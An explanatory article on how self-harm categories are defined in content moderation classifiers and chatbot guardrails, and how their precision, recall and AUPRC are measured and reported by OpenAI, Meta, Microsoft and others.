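# Self-harm categories in content moderation classifiers and their measured precision and recall

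## What is a self-harm classifier, and how are its errors counted?

A self-harm classifier is a program that scores how strongly a piece of text, or in some systems an image, matches a category covering suicide, self-injury and, in most systems, disordered eating. Developers first built these classifiers to moderate what people post online. Companies that run chatbots now also use them to check users' messages and the chatbot's replies, because some users tell a chatbot that they want to die and the chatbot can answer them badly. The classifier only produces a score, and other software or a member of staff acts on it.

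Developers can get a self-harm classifier through a moderation API, a hosted service that takes text or images and returns a list of harm categories with scores. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a free one with thirteen categories. Three concern self-harm, including separate ones for a speaker's own intent and for instructions.

The alternative is a guardrail classifier, a separate model that checks a chatbot's input or output. In *Llama Guard*, an early example from Meta, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued that existing moderation tools suited chatbots poorly because none distinguished between risk from the user and risk from the machine. The two need different tests because users mostly request things and chatbots mostly provide them. The existing tools also enforced one fixed policy. Llama Guard is itself a language model, and its instructions list and describe the categories,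 include the conversation, and state whether to assess the user's side or the chatbot's. Developers can change the policy by rewriting the instructions. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists newer guardrails from NVIDIA, Alibaba and others that follow the same pattern. The two product types have since become more similar, and OpenAI's service can now score a chatbot's input and output in one request.

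### Where the classifier sits

An application can check the user's message before the chatbot answers, while it can still withhold the message from the model or handle it differently. It can also check the reply, to see whether the chatbot has encouraged self-harm or explained how to do it. Many chatbots display a reply while the model is still producing it, but OpenAI returns scores for a streamed reply only once the full text exists. A developer must therefore either hold the text back or accept that the user has already read some of it. *SentGuard* (2026) presents a guardrail that labels an unfinished reply "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe". The surrounding software can then stop the model, replace the rest of the reply with a refusal, or restrict the rest to general safety information.

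Other classifiers run alongside the conversation without changing the chatbot's reply. In a post on protecting users' well-being, Anthropic describes a small model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai, its chatbot's website. When the model flags a conversation, a banner with helplines appears. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot, where an independent classifier supplements the conversational model's own handling of risk. The chatbot may still offer a crisis line when the classifier misses a message, so the classifier's error rate is not the same as the whole product's.

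The developer decides what happens after a flag, such as blocking the message, showing a crisis-line banner, queuing the conversation for human review, or only logging the flag. OpenAI tells developers to treat moderation scores as signals, "not as an automatic blocking decision", and warns that even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature in which trained staff review conversations flagged by automated monitoring. If the reviewers see a serious safety concern, a friend or relative the user has nominated receives a short notice.

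A mistake does more harm with some of these actions than with others. A user can dismiss an unneeded banner in a second, and Anthropic states in *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* that it would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. An unneeded message to a user's mother is more serious, which is presumably why OpenAI has people review the case before it sends one.

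### From text to flag

Suppose a user types "I don't want to be here any more". The application sends the sentence to a moderation API, where a model computes a score between 0 and 1 for every category. If the score for self-harm intent is 0.62, whether the sentence is flagged depends on the threshold, the cut-off above which a score counts as a yes. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the sentence, while a threshold of 0.7 would let it pass.

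OpenAI's guide includes an actual result for a still from a war film. The service flagged the image for violence, which scored 0.86, but not for graphic violence, which scored 0.38. Self-harm scored about 0.001. The service also returns one overall flag, which was positive here. Developers can use the flags or apply their own thresholds to the scores. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration.

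Llama Guard instead generates the word "safe" or "unsafe" at the start of its answer, and its score is the probability it assigns to that first word. To get a score for self-harm alone, Inan and colleagues included only that category in the instructions. For tools that return a score for each of many categories, they used the highest as the overall score. Among messages that any of these methods scores at 0.62, the share that come from people in crisis could be far above or below 62%, and measuring that share requires a test on labelled messages.

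### The four outcomes

Such a test needs a set of messages for which someone has already decided the right answer. For example, a set might contain 1,000 messages, of which 50 are crisis messages, meaning that the author discloses a present risk of suicide or self-injury. The share of positives, here 5%, is the set's prevalence. The classifier might flag 60 messages, 40 of them correctly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
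|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis message | 40 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) | 50 |
| Any other message | 20 false positives (FP) | 930 true negatives (TN) | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these four cells. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives the standard formulas. Medical papers use different names for several of these measures.

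| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 40 / 60 = 0.67 |
| Recall, or sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 40 / 50 = 0.80 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 930 / 950 = 0.979 |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20 / 950 = 2.1% |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 930 / 940 = 0.989 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 970 / 1,000 = 0.97 |
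| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.73 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that deserve a reviewer's attention. Recall is the share of people in crisis whom the classifier catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags. It is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong, but the two can differ widely. In the example, the classifier flags only 2.1% of harmless messages, yet a third of its flags are mistakes.

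Accuracy is nearly useless here, because a program that never flags anything would score 0.95 on these messages while missing every one that involves self-harm. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. It weighs the two equally, which doesn't suit a developer who thinks missing a crisis is worse than showing an unnecessary banner. The F2 score gives more weight to recall and is 0.77 in the example.

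Some of these measures depend on the make-up of the test set and some do not. Recall looks only at the crisis messages and the false-positive rate only at the others, so adding more harmless messages of the same sort leaves both where they were. Precision mixes the groups. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, writes out the link, with r for the number of positives divided by the number of negatives:

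precision = recall / (recall + false-positive rate / r)

In the example, r is 50/950, and the formula gives 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.40), which is 0.67 again. F1 also depends on r because it is calculated partly from precision. Precision measured on a test set that is half crisis messages therefore does not apply to a live chatbot, where crises are rare.

### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more people in crisis but raises more false alarms. On the same 1,000 messages, a lower cut-off might produce 150 flags, 48 of them correct, raising recall to 0.96 and lowering precision to 0.32. A strict cut-off might produce 20 flags, 19 of them correct, for a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.38, and would miss 31 of the 50 people in crisis. Lowering the threshold can never reduce recall, but it usually reduces precision.

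In an audit of the chatbot Ash, Stamatis and colleagues, several of whom work for Slingshot AI, had a language model assess each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury and used the number of positive verdicts as a score from 0 to 4. In a batch of 10,000 conversations from September 2025, they flagged every conversation with at least one positive verdict, which gave 576 flags. Requiring at least three would have left 258. Among the other 318, the review found no at-risk user whom Ash had left without crisis resources, and the team used a cut-off of three for the next batch.

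They then drew 600 conversations at random and had clinicians label them without seeing the model's labels. The clinicians found 6 cases. At the cut-off of three, the model had flagged 11 conversations, including all 6, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 54.5%. Stamatis and colleagues call this a deliberately conservative setting that favours recall, suited to a filter that sends flagged conversations to clinicians. Because the recall figure is based on only six conversations, its 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%.

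Precision and recall change with the threshold, so researchers often report a summary over all thresholds. They calculate precision and recall at each threshold and plot the pairs with recall on the horizontal axis. The summary is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). One common way to estimate it is to rank the messages from highest to lowest score, calculate the precision at each true positive's position in the ranking, and average those values. If five messages include two crisis messages, ranked first and third, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3 and the average is 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1. Systems that return only yes or no, without a score, produce a single point, so they have no curve to measure.

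An AUPRC should be compared with that of a classifier that assigns scores at random, which on average equals the prevalence, the share of crisis messages in the test set. Whatever the threshold, the messages this classifier flags are a random sample of the test set, so its precision is, on average, the prevalence. The precision-recall curve is therefore a flat line at that height, and the area under it is 0.05 for the 1,000 messages above and 0.5 for a test set that is half crisis messages. An AUPRC of 0.6 would be a large improvement on chance for the first test set and a small one for the second.

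Some papers report AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate. A random classifier has an AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence. Saito and Rehmsmeier warn that ROC plots can look reassuring when negatives far outnumber positives, because even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms when there are many harmless messages.

AUPRC also has weaknesses. Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, object that it takes an arithmetic mean of precision values while F1 uses a harmonic mean, so the two measures assume different scales. Developers also cannot work out from an AUPRC how many crises a model misses at a particular threshold. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the accuracy of its moderation model in this form, with one AUPRC per category.

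### What counts as a right answer

Each of the measures above compares the classifier's output with a reference label, the answer that the test set's builders treated as correct. For self-harm, that label may record a policy match, meaning that the text falls under the developer's written definition of the category, regardless of who wrote the text or why. It may instead record whether the author is at risk.

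A classifier can correctly flag a conversation under its own criteria when the user is not in danger, and this happens often enough to affect how errors are counted. Anthropic states in its protocol on suicide and self-harm that its detection should also pick up users who want to help a third party in distress, and fiction with significant themes of suicide. A crisis banner shown to a novelist writing such fiction is therefore correct under the protocol, but it is a false positive if the aim is to find people in danger.

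The choice of label can change both precision and recall, as the example of 1,000 messages shows. Suppose the policy covers all 50 crisis messages and another 50, mostly stories and questions about a friend, and that 15 of the 20 false positives are among the additional 50. With the same 60 flags, 55 are now correct, so precision rises from 0.67 to 0.92. Recall falls from 0.80 to 0.55 because the classifier found only 55 of the 100 messages the policy covers. Policies also differ between developers, and Inan and colleagues point out that two policies can set different boundaries even where their categories match.

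Clinicians' labels come closer to measuring risk, but they are still interpretations of a text. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians review 794 messages already labeled in an NVIDIA safety dataset. The clinicians changed 55 labels, 26 from safe to unsafe and 29 from unsafe to safe. Nelson and colleagues also note that clinicians detect crises only slightly better than chance, citing studies of how well clinicians' assessments predicted later suicide attempts. On a second set of 1,800 messages, two clinicians agreed almost perfectly about which ones expressed a crisis. Language models wrote all 1,800, so there was no person whose risk could be checked, and recall on that set measures how often a classifier agrees with the clinicians' interpretation.

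## What does each system count as self-harm?

Developers largely agree on which acts belong in a self-harm category, but they differ on how a text must relate to those acts to count. OpenAI includes any text that depicts self-harm, Meta includes only text that enables or favours it, and Microsoft includes all language related to it. The same message can therefore match one developer's policy but not another's, even if both classifiers work perfectly.

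### OpenAI's three labels

OpenAI's moderation model gives each of its three self-harm labels a separate score and flag. The main label, self-harm, covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" acts such as suicide, cutting and eating disorders. Self-harm/intent covers content in which the speaker expresses that they are engaging in such acts or intend to. Self-harm/instructions covers content that encourages the acts or gives instructions or advice on committing them. OpenAI gives these definitions in its June 2026 sheet for developers and uses the same wording in its API reference, *Moderations*.

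"Depicts" is the broadest of these verbs, because news reports, memoirs and novels can all depict a suicide without approving of it or harming anyone. OpenAI's definition of sexual content excludes sex education and wellness, but its self-harm definition has no exception for journalism, education or fiction.

The intent label comes closest to identifying a person in danger, but it covers only present acts and future intentions. Someone who writes "I wish I could go to sleep and not wake up" expresses a wish to be dead, known as passive suicidal ideation, but states no intention to act. Neither that message nor a mention of an attempt last month clearly fits the definition. Yet *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, identifies past behaviour as the strongest predictor of suicide. The definition also refers to a "speaker", who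 may not be the author, as in a song lyric or a novel with a first-person narrator.

It is unclear whether the instructions label covers requests for instructions. Someone who asks how to kill themselves gives no instructions, so on a strict reading the label applies only to answers. However, OpenAI also defines its illicit label in terms of giving advice or instruction, and its example is the phrase "how to shoplift". If OpenAI treats self-harm the same way, a question about methods would count, but OpenAI gives no such example for self-harm.

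The definitions also don't make intent and instructions subsets of the main label. OpenAI defines threatening harassment as harassment that also includes violence or serious harm, but it uses no such wording for self-harm. Developers therefore need to check all three labels. The overall flag can't replace this check because it is positive whenever any category is. For example, the violence label covers content that "depicts death", so a message about a relative's suicide could trigger the overall flag but no self-harm label.

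### The MLCommons list and Llama Guard

Meta's current Llama Guard models take their categories from MLCommons, an organisation that publishes AI benchmarks. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) listed 13 hazard categories and tested seven, including suicide and self-harm. To qualify, a category had to involve widely recognised illegal activity or pose particularly high risks to society or individuals. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes version 1.0, has 12 categories and defines each more fully.

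Under that definition, a chatbot's response is unacceptable if it would "enable, encourage, or endorse" intentional self-harm, meaning suicide, self-injury or disordered eating. Responses that describe self-harm or provide information about it are acceptable. So are responses that encourage smoking or extreme sports, because people don't do either in order to injure themselves.

MLCommons also gives its annotators guidance on borderline cases:

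- They judge the response and use the user's message only as context.
- They tend to treat truly ambiguous content as benign.
- They accept general information of the kind a search engine would provide, but not uncommon knowledge that would enable self-harm, even if the user shows no sign of vulnerability.
- They allow characters in a story to say things that the chatbot could not say in its own voice.

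A suicide scene in a novel is therefore acceptable in principle, but one that explains an obscure method in usable detail probably is not. MLCommons designed the list to classify hazardous content in responses, not to assess the risk of actual harm.

Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, repeats the half of this definition that covers unacceptable content almost word for word under the code S11, but omits the half that permits description and information. The definition begins with the word "Responses", although Meta also offers the model for checking users' messages. It is unclear from the definition how a user's message such as "I want to die", which doesn't enable or encourage anything, could violate the category. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any violated categories, but it gives no severity level.

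*Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta's instructions for running the model, words the category differently, as content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" self-harm. A reply that calls cutting an understandable way to cope might excuse it without endorsing it, so the two versions could lead to different classifications of the same reply.

The category codes also change between versions. In Meta's prompt format for Llama Guard 2, S10 is self-harm and S11 is sexual content. If a developer switched to Llama Guard 2 from the version where S11 is self-harm, an application that shows a crisis banner for every S11 would show it for sexual content instead.

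*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) presents a small classifier whose self-harm category corresponds to MLCommons category S11 but covers only "encouragement of, or instructions for, suicide and self-injury", which leaves out disordered eating. The paper also notes that public data contains few self-harm examples to train on.

### Microsoft, NVIDIA and Google

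Self-harm is one of four categories in Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation API. Microsoft's *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety* defines it as language "related to physical actions" intended to injure one's own body or kill oneself. The definition is mainly about subject matter, so it can cover text that opposes suicide, mourns it or reports it. Another version of Microsoft's definition lists eating disorders as an example and, more surprisingly, bullying and intimidation.

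Microsoft then separates harmless from harmful uses by severity. Its *content filter severity levels* grades each category as safe, low, medium or high. The API returns these levels as 0, 2, 4 and 6, according to Microsoft's *Public Preview* announcement. The numbers are ordered grades, so developers cannot convert an Azure 4 into an OpenAI score such as 0.6. The safe level includes text about self-harm in general, journalistic, scientific, medical or similar professional contexts. "General" might cover a grieving parent's message, but the list does not mention personal accounts or fiction.

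NVIDIA's example prompt for its guardrail Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B ContentSafety lists the category as "S6: Suicide and Self Harm" and does not define it. NVIDIA's multilingual guardrail uses the same entry, also without a definition. A developer who also uses Meta's Llama Guard has to keep the codes apart, because S6 there means specialised advice.

NemoGuard's training data must therefore define the category's boundaries. According to NVIDIA's *Model Overview*, the company trained it on about 30,000 annotated prompts and responses. The categories come from *Aegis2.0* (2025), which defines 12 core risks and nine finer ones. Annotators could describe a risk in their own words if no category fit, and the research team later turned these descriptions into the nine finer risks. NemoGuard's list also has a "Needs Caution" category. Developers cannot tell from the prompt whether an ambiguous message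 about death belongs there, under self-harm, or in neither.

Google's Gemini filters include self-harm under "dangerous" content, according to Saltz and Leibowicz, so a flag for that category alone could refer to suicide or some other dangerous activity. Their primer also describes the Gemini app redirecting users to crisis resources when it rates a prompt as highly likely to concern suicide or self-harm, so Google presumably makes a finer distinction in its own app.

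| System | What the text must do | Acts named | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, self-harm | Promote, encourage or depict the acts | Suicide, cutting, eating disorders | Score from 0 to 1, and a flag |
| OpenAI, self-harm/intent | Express that the speaker is engaging in the acts or intends to | Same | Same |
| OpenAI, self-harm/instructions | Encourage the acts, or give instructions or advice | Same | Same |
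| *AILuminate* | Enable, encourage or endorse the acts in a chatbot's response | Suicide, self-injury, disordered eating | Violating or not |
| Llama Guard 4, S11 | Same on the model card; "excuse" replaces "endorse" in the prompt | Same | Safe or unsafe, with category codes |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Relate to the acts | Injuring or killing oneself, eating disorders | Severity 0, 2, 4 or 6 |
| NemoGuard, S6 | Not stated in the prompt | Suicide and self-harm | Safe or unsafe, with categories |

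### Harm to readers and risk to the author

These definitions mix two things that developers might want to detect: harmful content, which could lead a reader to injure or kill themselves, and risk to the writer. Someone who sells lethal drugs to suicidal people writes very harmful posts but may be in no danger. A teenager who tells a chatbot that their family would be better off without them is unlikely to harm a reader but may need help urgently.

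Park, Baik and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus*, present a Korean classification that concerns harm to readers alone. They argue that earlier research on suicide posts mostly tried to predict the author's risk and neglected the effect on readers. Their classes follow legality as well as harm because South Korea has treated the dissemination of suicide-inducing content as illegal since 2019. Each class has a corresponding moderation action.

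| Class | Definition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal | Actively encourages others to kill themselves, or assists them | Report to the police and the platform |
| Harmful | Not as dangerous as illegal content, but would clearly lead ordinary readers to suicide or self-injury | Report to the platform |
| Potentially harmful | May trigger some people, but not others, and may even help some | A moderator decides whether to report it to the platform |
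| Harmless | Helps prevent suicide, or gives neutral information about it | None |
| Non-suicide | Has nothing to do with suicide | None |

The team collected 43,244 posts from Twitter, a question-and-answer site, support forums and an online community. Most of these posts were not harmful, so the researchers had GPT models sort them provisionally and then sampled from each class. This reduced the number of distressing posts the annotators had to read. Because of the sampling, the proportions in the final corpus do not show how common each class is online.

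Two medical experts, one of them a professor of psychiatry, labelled each sampled post independently. They could see any images, the earlier posts in the thread, and details such as view counts. A third expert joined them to settle disagreements. Agreement on the five classes reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The experts revised the written definitions after each of three rounds and ended with 25 subcategories. The finished corpus has 452 posts, 55 of them illegal and 56 harmful. The team removed another 14 because they concerned games, comics and other subcultures that none of the annotators could interpret.

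None of the Korean system's actions offers the author help. If a user quietly says they feel hopeless, the system could class the post as harmless, and a moderator would never see it. That is reasonable for a system that protects readers, but it would be a serious omission in a chatbot, where the author is usually the only human reader.

Assessing the author requires different information. Saltz and Leibowicz explain that clinicians combine a person's words with their circumstances and history. Most AI systems have no access to that history. Some verbal signs also don't mention death. One of the primer's examples is "These days I think I am a burden on society", because feeling like a burden can contribute to a desire for suicide. None of the definitions from OpenAI, Meta or Microsoft covers that sentence, since it doesn't refer to an act of self-harm.

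The categories also combine suicide with non-suicidal self-injury, which people do without intending to die. Saltz and Leibowicz describe the two as distinct, although they often occur in the same person and self-injury raises the risk of suicide. A flag in a combined category does not show which of the two a user has disclosed.

### Six sentences under three definitions

The table applies the developers' wording literally to six invented sentences to show how far the definitions diverge. It takes each sentence in its ordinary meaning, as if a user had sent it to a chatbot. The actual classifiers may respond differently. The Llama Guard entries use the wording on the model card, and the Azure entries show whether the category applies, regardless of severity.

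| Sentence | OpenAI's labels | Llama Guard 4, S11 | Azure, self-harm | Does the author disclose a present risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: "I am going to kill myself tonight." | Intent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Request for methods: "How can I end my life?" | Unclear: intent or instructions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bereaved parent: "My son took his own life in March." | Unclear: self-harm | No | Yes | No |
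| Worried friend: "My friend has started cutting herself again." | Unclear: self-harm | No | Yes | No |
| Novel scene: "Marta left the letter on the table and stepped off the bridge." | Self-harm | No | Yes | No |
| Idiom: "I'm killing myself to finish this essay." | None | No | No | No |

OpenAI's main label applies to the novel scene because the sentence depicts a suicide, so a flag would follow the policy even though it would be a false alarm. If the novelist rewrote the scene in the first person, with Marta announcing her plan, the intent label would also apply under a literal reading.

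The results for the parent and the friend are unclear because OpenAI does not say whether mentioning an act counts as depicting it. Both messages report self-harm without describing it, so two careful annotators could label them differently. For the same reason, the disclosure might match the main label as well as the intent label.

S11 applies to none of the six, including both messages from people at risk. Its definition covers what a chatbot should not produce, such as a reply that answered the request with a method. Llama Guard may still flag the disclosure or the request, because Meta trained it to classify prompts as well as responses. But anyone who uses it to find users in crisis is relying on behaviour that the published definition doesn't describe.

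Azure's category includes both people at risk and three who are not. Its severity levels may remove some of these false alarms, for example if the parent's sentence counts as a "general" use and receives a 0. It is less clear which level the novel scene would receive. The levels grade the language of a message and may not reflect how much danger its author is in.

### Policies that developers write themselves

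Some systems let developers replace the standard definitions. Meta allows this in Llama Guard 4, as it did in the original Llama Guard, and NVIDIA's NemoGuard also accepts new categories and policies in its instructions. NVIDIA presents a newer model, *nemotron content safety reasoning 4b*, mainly as a customisable classifier for enforcing particular guidelines. A company that wants to find people in danger could define its category as "the author says that they currently wish to die or to injure themselves" and exclude bereavement, concern for others, and fiction.

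Park and colleagues tested how much the written definition matters. They gave GPT-3.5 the same posts with progressively more detailed instructions and measured how well it separated the illegal and harmful classes from the rest. With only the names of the five classes, it reached an F1 of 0.38 and a recall of 0.66. With full descriptions of the classes and all 25 subcategories, F1 rose to 0.59 and recall to 0.87. Precision, calculated from these figures, rose from about 0.26 to about 0.45. With the longer instructions, the model therefore found more of the harmful posts, and a smaller share of the posts it flagged were mistakes.

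When the researchers added a description of each class but no subcategories, recall fell from 0.66 to 0.58 and F1 barely changed. Most of the improvement came after they added subcategories, which divide each class into more specific kinds of post. This suggests that developers should list difficult cases individually rather than rely on a better one-sentence definition.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the researchers had not trained it for this task. A classifier such as NemoGuard has learned from thousands of labelled examples and may depend less on the wording of its prompt. The more capable GPT-4 did better in Park and colleagues' tests, with a best F1 of 0.77 on the same distinction, but it also received the detailed definitions.

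The accuracy figures that Meta or NVIDIA publish for their standard categories do not apply to a rewritten definition, so the developer needs a new set of messages labelled under that definition to measure accuracy.

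## What accuracy do developers report for their own self-harm categories?

In its June 2026 sheet for developers, OpenAI reports the accuracy of its three self-harm labels as AUPRC, which summarizes precision across all thresholds. The figure is 0.841 for the main self-harm label, 0.826 for self-harm/intent and 0.673 for self-harm/instructions. These rank fourth, sixth and twelfth among the thirteen categories, which range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content.

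AUPRC depends on the share of positives in the test set, so the figure for instructions may be low simply because the test set contains fewer of them than other kinds of self-harm text, even if the model recognises them equally well. OpenAI does not publish the share of positives for any category.

The results are also older than the sheet. OpenAI ran the tests when it released the model, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, in September 2024, and says the results do not cover more recent datasets or models. The tests used only text, although the model also applies all three self-harm labels to images.

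OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the model since then. In May 2026, its API reference still listed the dated version from September 2024. In August 2026, its moderation guide still directed developers to "omni-moderation-latest", the name OpenAI launched the model under.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), reports that the model is built on GPT-4o and scored 42% better than its predecessor on an internal test in 40 languages. That result combines the categories, so it does not show how well the model detects self-harm. OpenAI also claims that the scores are now calibrated, meaning they better reflect the probability that a text matches the policy. If so, about 80% of texts with a self-harm score of 0.8 should match, but only in a mix of texts similar to the one OpenAI used for calibration.

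### How OpenAI trains the classifier

For details of the model's training data, OpenAI refers developers to a paper on an earlier version. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replaced the final layer of a small GPT model with eight small networks, one for each category the service then had.

Their main difficulty was that self-harm is rare. Only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, or 1 in 2,500, included it, so annotators reading random prompts would find very few examples. The team therefore used active learning, in which the current model helps to choose what people label next:

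1. The team draws a large random sample of production traffic, masks personal information, and scores every text with the latest model.
2. It selects some texts at random, some that score above a threshold, and some that score close to 0.5, where the model is least certain.
3. Annotators label the selected texts, and the team trains the next model on the enlarged dataset.

Markov and colleagues compared this method with purely random selection, running each for three rounds of about 2,000 texts. Self-harm made up 0.09% of the randomly selected texts (roughly 5 examples) and 1.85% of those selected by active learning (roughly 110).

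Active learning needs a first model to do the scoring. The team found few public datasets on self-harm to train one, so it had GPT-3 write examples from a template that specified the act, the narrator, the narrator's age and the type of text. The template also required a randomly chosen word and prohibited the phrase "self-harm", presumably so that the classifier would not just learn to look for that phrase. In the published example, the narrator is a friend of the person who self-harmed, so the training texts were not limited to people describing their own danger.

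More synthetic text did not always help. When the researchers added unreviewed examples amounting to twice their labelled dataset, the model became less accurate.

The developers also checked the annotators' work. For each category, auditors relabelled 10 texts that annotators had marked as positive and 10 that the model had scored above 50%. The developers then calculated the annotators' F1 against the auditors' labels. They didn't use simple agreement because, like accuracy, it can be high just because positives are rare.

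Markov and colleagues showed how much the classifier depended on real traffic by training models on three datasets, each containing the previous one, and testing them on production texts. They also tried domain adaptation, a training method that uses unlabelled production texts to make the model less sensitive to differences between public and production data.

| Training data | Self-harm AUPRC, standard training | With domain adaptation |
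|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public texts | 0.063 | 0.281 |
| The same, plus 69,000 synthetic texts | 0.086 | 0.296 |
| The same, plus 60,000 labelled production texts | 0.621 | 0.632 |

A model trained only on public and synthetic data was nearly useless for finding self-harm in OpenAI's traffic. Domain adaptation helped this model a great deal, but it hardly helped once the team had labelled production texts.

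The best of these results is well below the 0.807 that Markov and colleagues report for self-harm on public texts. The two tests used different models and probably had different shares of positives, so the gap does not measure how much harder production traffic is. The 0.841 in the 2026 sheet also comes from public texts. OpenAI tests the current model on production data too, but does not publish those results. In 2022 it gave privacy and legal reasons for not sharing its production test set.

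The self-harm figure rose from 0.807 to 0.841 over two years, but the two results may not be directly comparable. Over the same period, the figure for sexual content fell from 0.970 to 0.950 and the one for hate from 0.797 to 0.790, while harassment rose from 0.619 to 0.832. The self-harm definition also changed, from covering graphic descriptions of self-harm and support for it in 2022 to covering any depiction now. OpenAI doesn't explain whether it relabelled the test texts to match.

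### What the public test set contains

OpenAI links to its public test data, a dataset it released with the 2022 paper. The dataset contains 1,680 texts, some from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some written by language models. The copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, is titled *openai moderation api evaluation*. It has a single self-harm label and none for intent or instructions, so OpenAI must have used additional labels or texts to calculate those two figures, but the sheet doesn't describe them.

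OpenAI also does not report the number of self-harm positives in the test or a confidence interval. In the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, 20 of the first 49 texts are labeled positive for self-harm, 28 are labeled negative, and one has no self-harm label. The share of positives in the whole dataset is probably much lower, because those first texts are mostly about injury and the dataset also covers seven other categories.

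Results are less certain when the test set has fewer positives. If a classifier found 40 of 50 self-harm texts, its recall would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. If it found 160 of 200, the interval would be about 74% to 85%. Unless the test set has several hundred positives, a difference as small as the one between 0.807 and 0.841 could easily be due to chance.

These labels record whether a text matches the policy, not whether its author is at risk. One text labeled positive states only that the author began self-harming at about 11, and another discusses covering scars with tattoos. Neither discloses a present danger. A long account by someone who self-harmed for years and then found relief in an online game is labeled negative.

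Some of the distinctions are hard to follow. In each of two short stories, a woman comes close to killing herself and then changes her mind. The story that describes the blade in her hand is labeled positive, while the one that goes on to describe her recovery is labeled negative. The requirement for graphic description might explain the difference, but a careful reader could easily label both stories the same way. A classifier whose output differed from such labels would lose accuracy even if it had made no mistake that matters to a developer.

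### Llama Guard's results from 2023

Inan and colleagues published a similar breakdown for the first Llama Guard, along with results for its competitors. They took opening messages from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness and had one of Meta's models write replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, which usually tries to provoke harmful behaviour from models, labelled the 13,997 message-reply pairs. The researchers trained Llama Guard on a random three quarters of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

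The table gives their results for self-harm. Precision and recall are for a threshold of 0.5, except for Azure's. Azure returns severity levels, so the researchers chose the level that gave the best average precision on the dataset. Azure and GPT-4 have no AUPRC because neither returned probability scores.

| System | AUPRC, prompts | Precision / recall, prompts | AUPRC, responses | Precision / recall, responses |
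|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.842 | 0.821 / 0.885 | 0.943 | 0.913 / 0.750 |
| OpenAI's API | 0.417 | 0.250 / 0.800 | 0.666 | 0.208 / 0.875 |
| Perspective API | 0.107 | 0.155 / 0.600 | 0.093 | 0.115 / 0.750 |
| Azure | n/a | 0.094 / 0.960 | n/a | 0.220 / 0.833 |
| GPT-4 | n/a | 0.039 / 1.000 | n/a | 0.064 / 0.875 |

These results describe systems that are several years old, and they rest on very few examples. The full dataset contained 89 self-harm prompts and 96 self-harm responses before the split. The published precision and recall values are consistent with a test set containing about 25 of each. For example, Llama Guard's recall of 0.885 on prompts corresponds to detecting 23 of 26, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 96%.

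The same values imply that OpenAI's API caught 20 of 25 self-harm prompts and raised about 60 false alarms, while Azure caught 24 and raised about 230. Llama Guard raised only about five. The competitors' main weakness in this test was therefore precision, and several of them caught about as many self-harm prompts as Llama Guard did.

Part of that weakness comes from how Inan and colleagues scored the commercial services. They had Llama Guard look for self-harm alone, but they saw no straightforward way to match the services' separate scores to Meta's categories, so they evidently used each service's highest score in any category. They report a self-harm result even for Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that detects abusive comments and has no self-harm category. Under this scoring, a harmless prompt that OpenAI's API rated as violent would count as a false alarm for self-harm,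 so the 0.417 does not measure the accuracy of OpenAI's own self-harm label.

Another choice favoured the competitors, which had to separate self-harm prompts only from harmless ones, while Llama Guard had to separate them from all other prompts, including those about violence or crime. Inan and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the competitors' results optimistic. With about 25 positives, a random classifier would have an AUPRC of about 0.014 on the competitors' version of the test and 0.007 on Llama Guard's, so even 0.417 is a large improvement on chance.

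### The advantage of testing on one's own data

Inan and colleagues also compared the systems on data that Meta had not labelled, but only on overall classification as safe or unsafe. The results show how much better a developer's system scores on the developer's own test.

| Prompts | Llama Guard, overall AUPRC | OpenAI's API, overall AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's test set | 0.945 | 0.764 |
| OpenAI's public test set | 0.847 | 0.856 |
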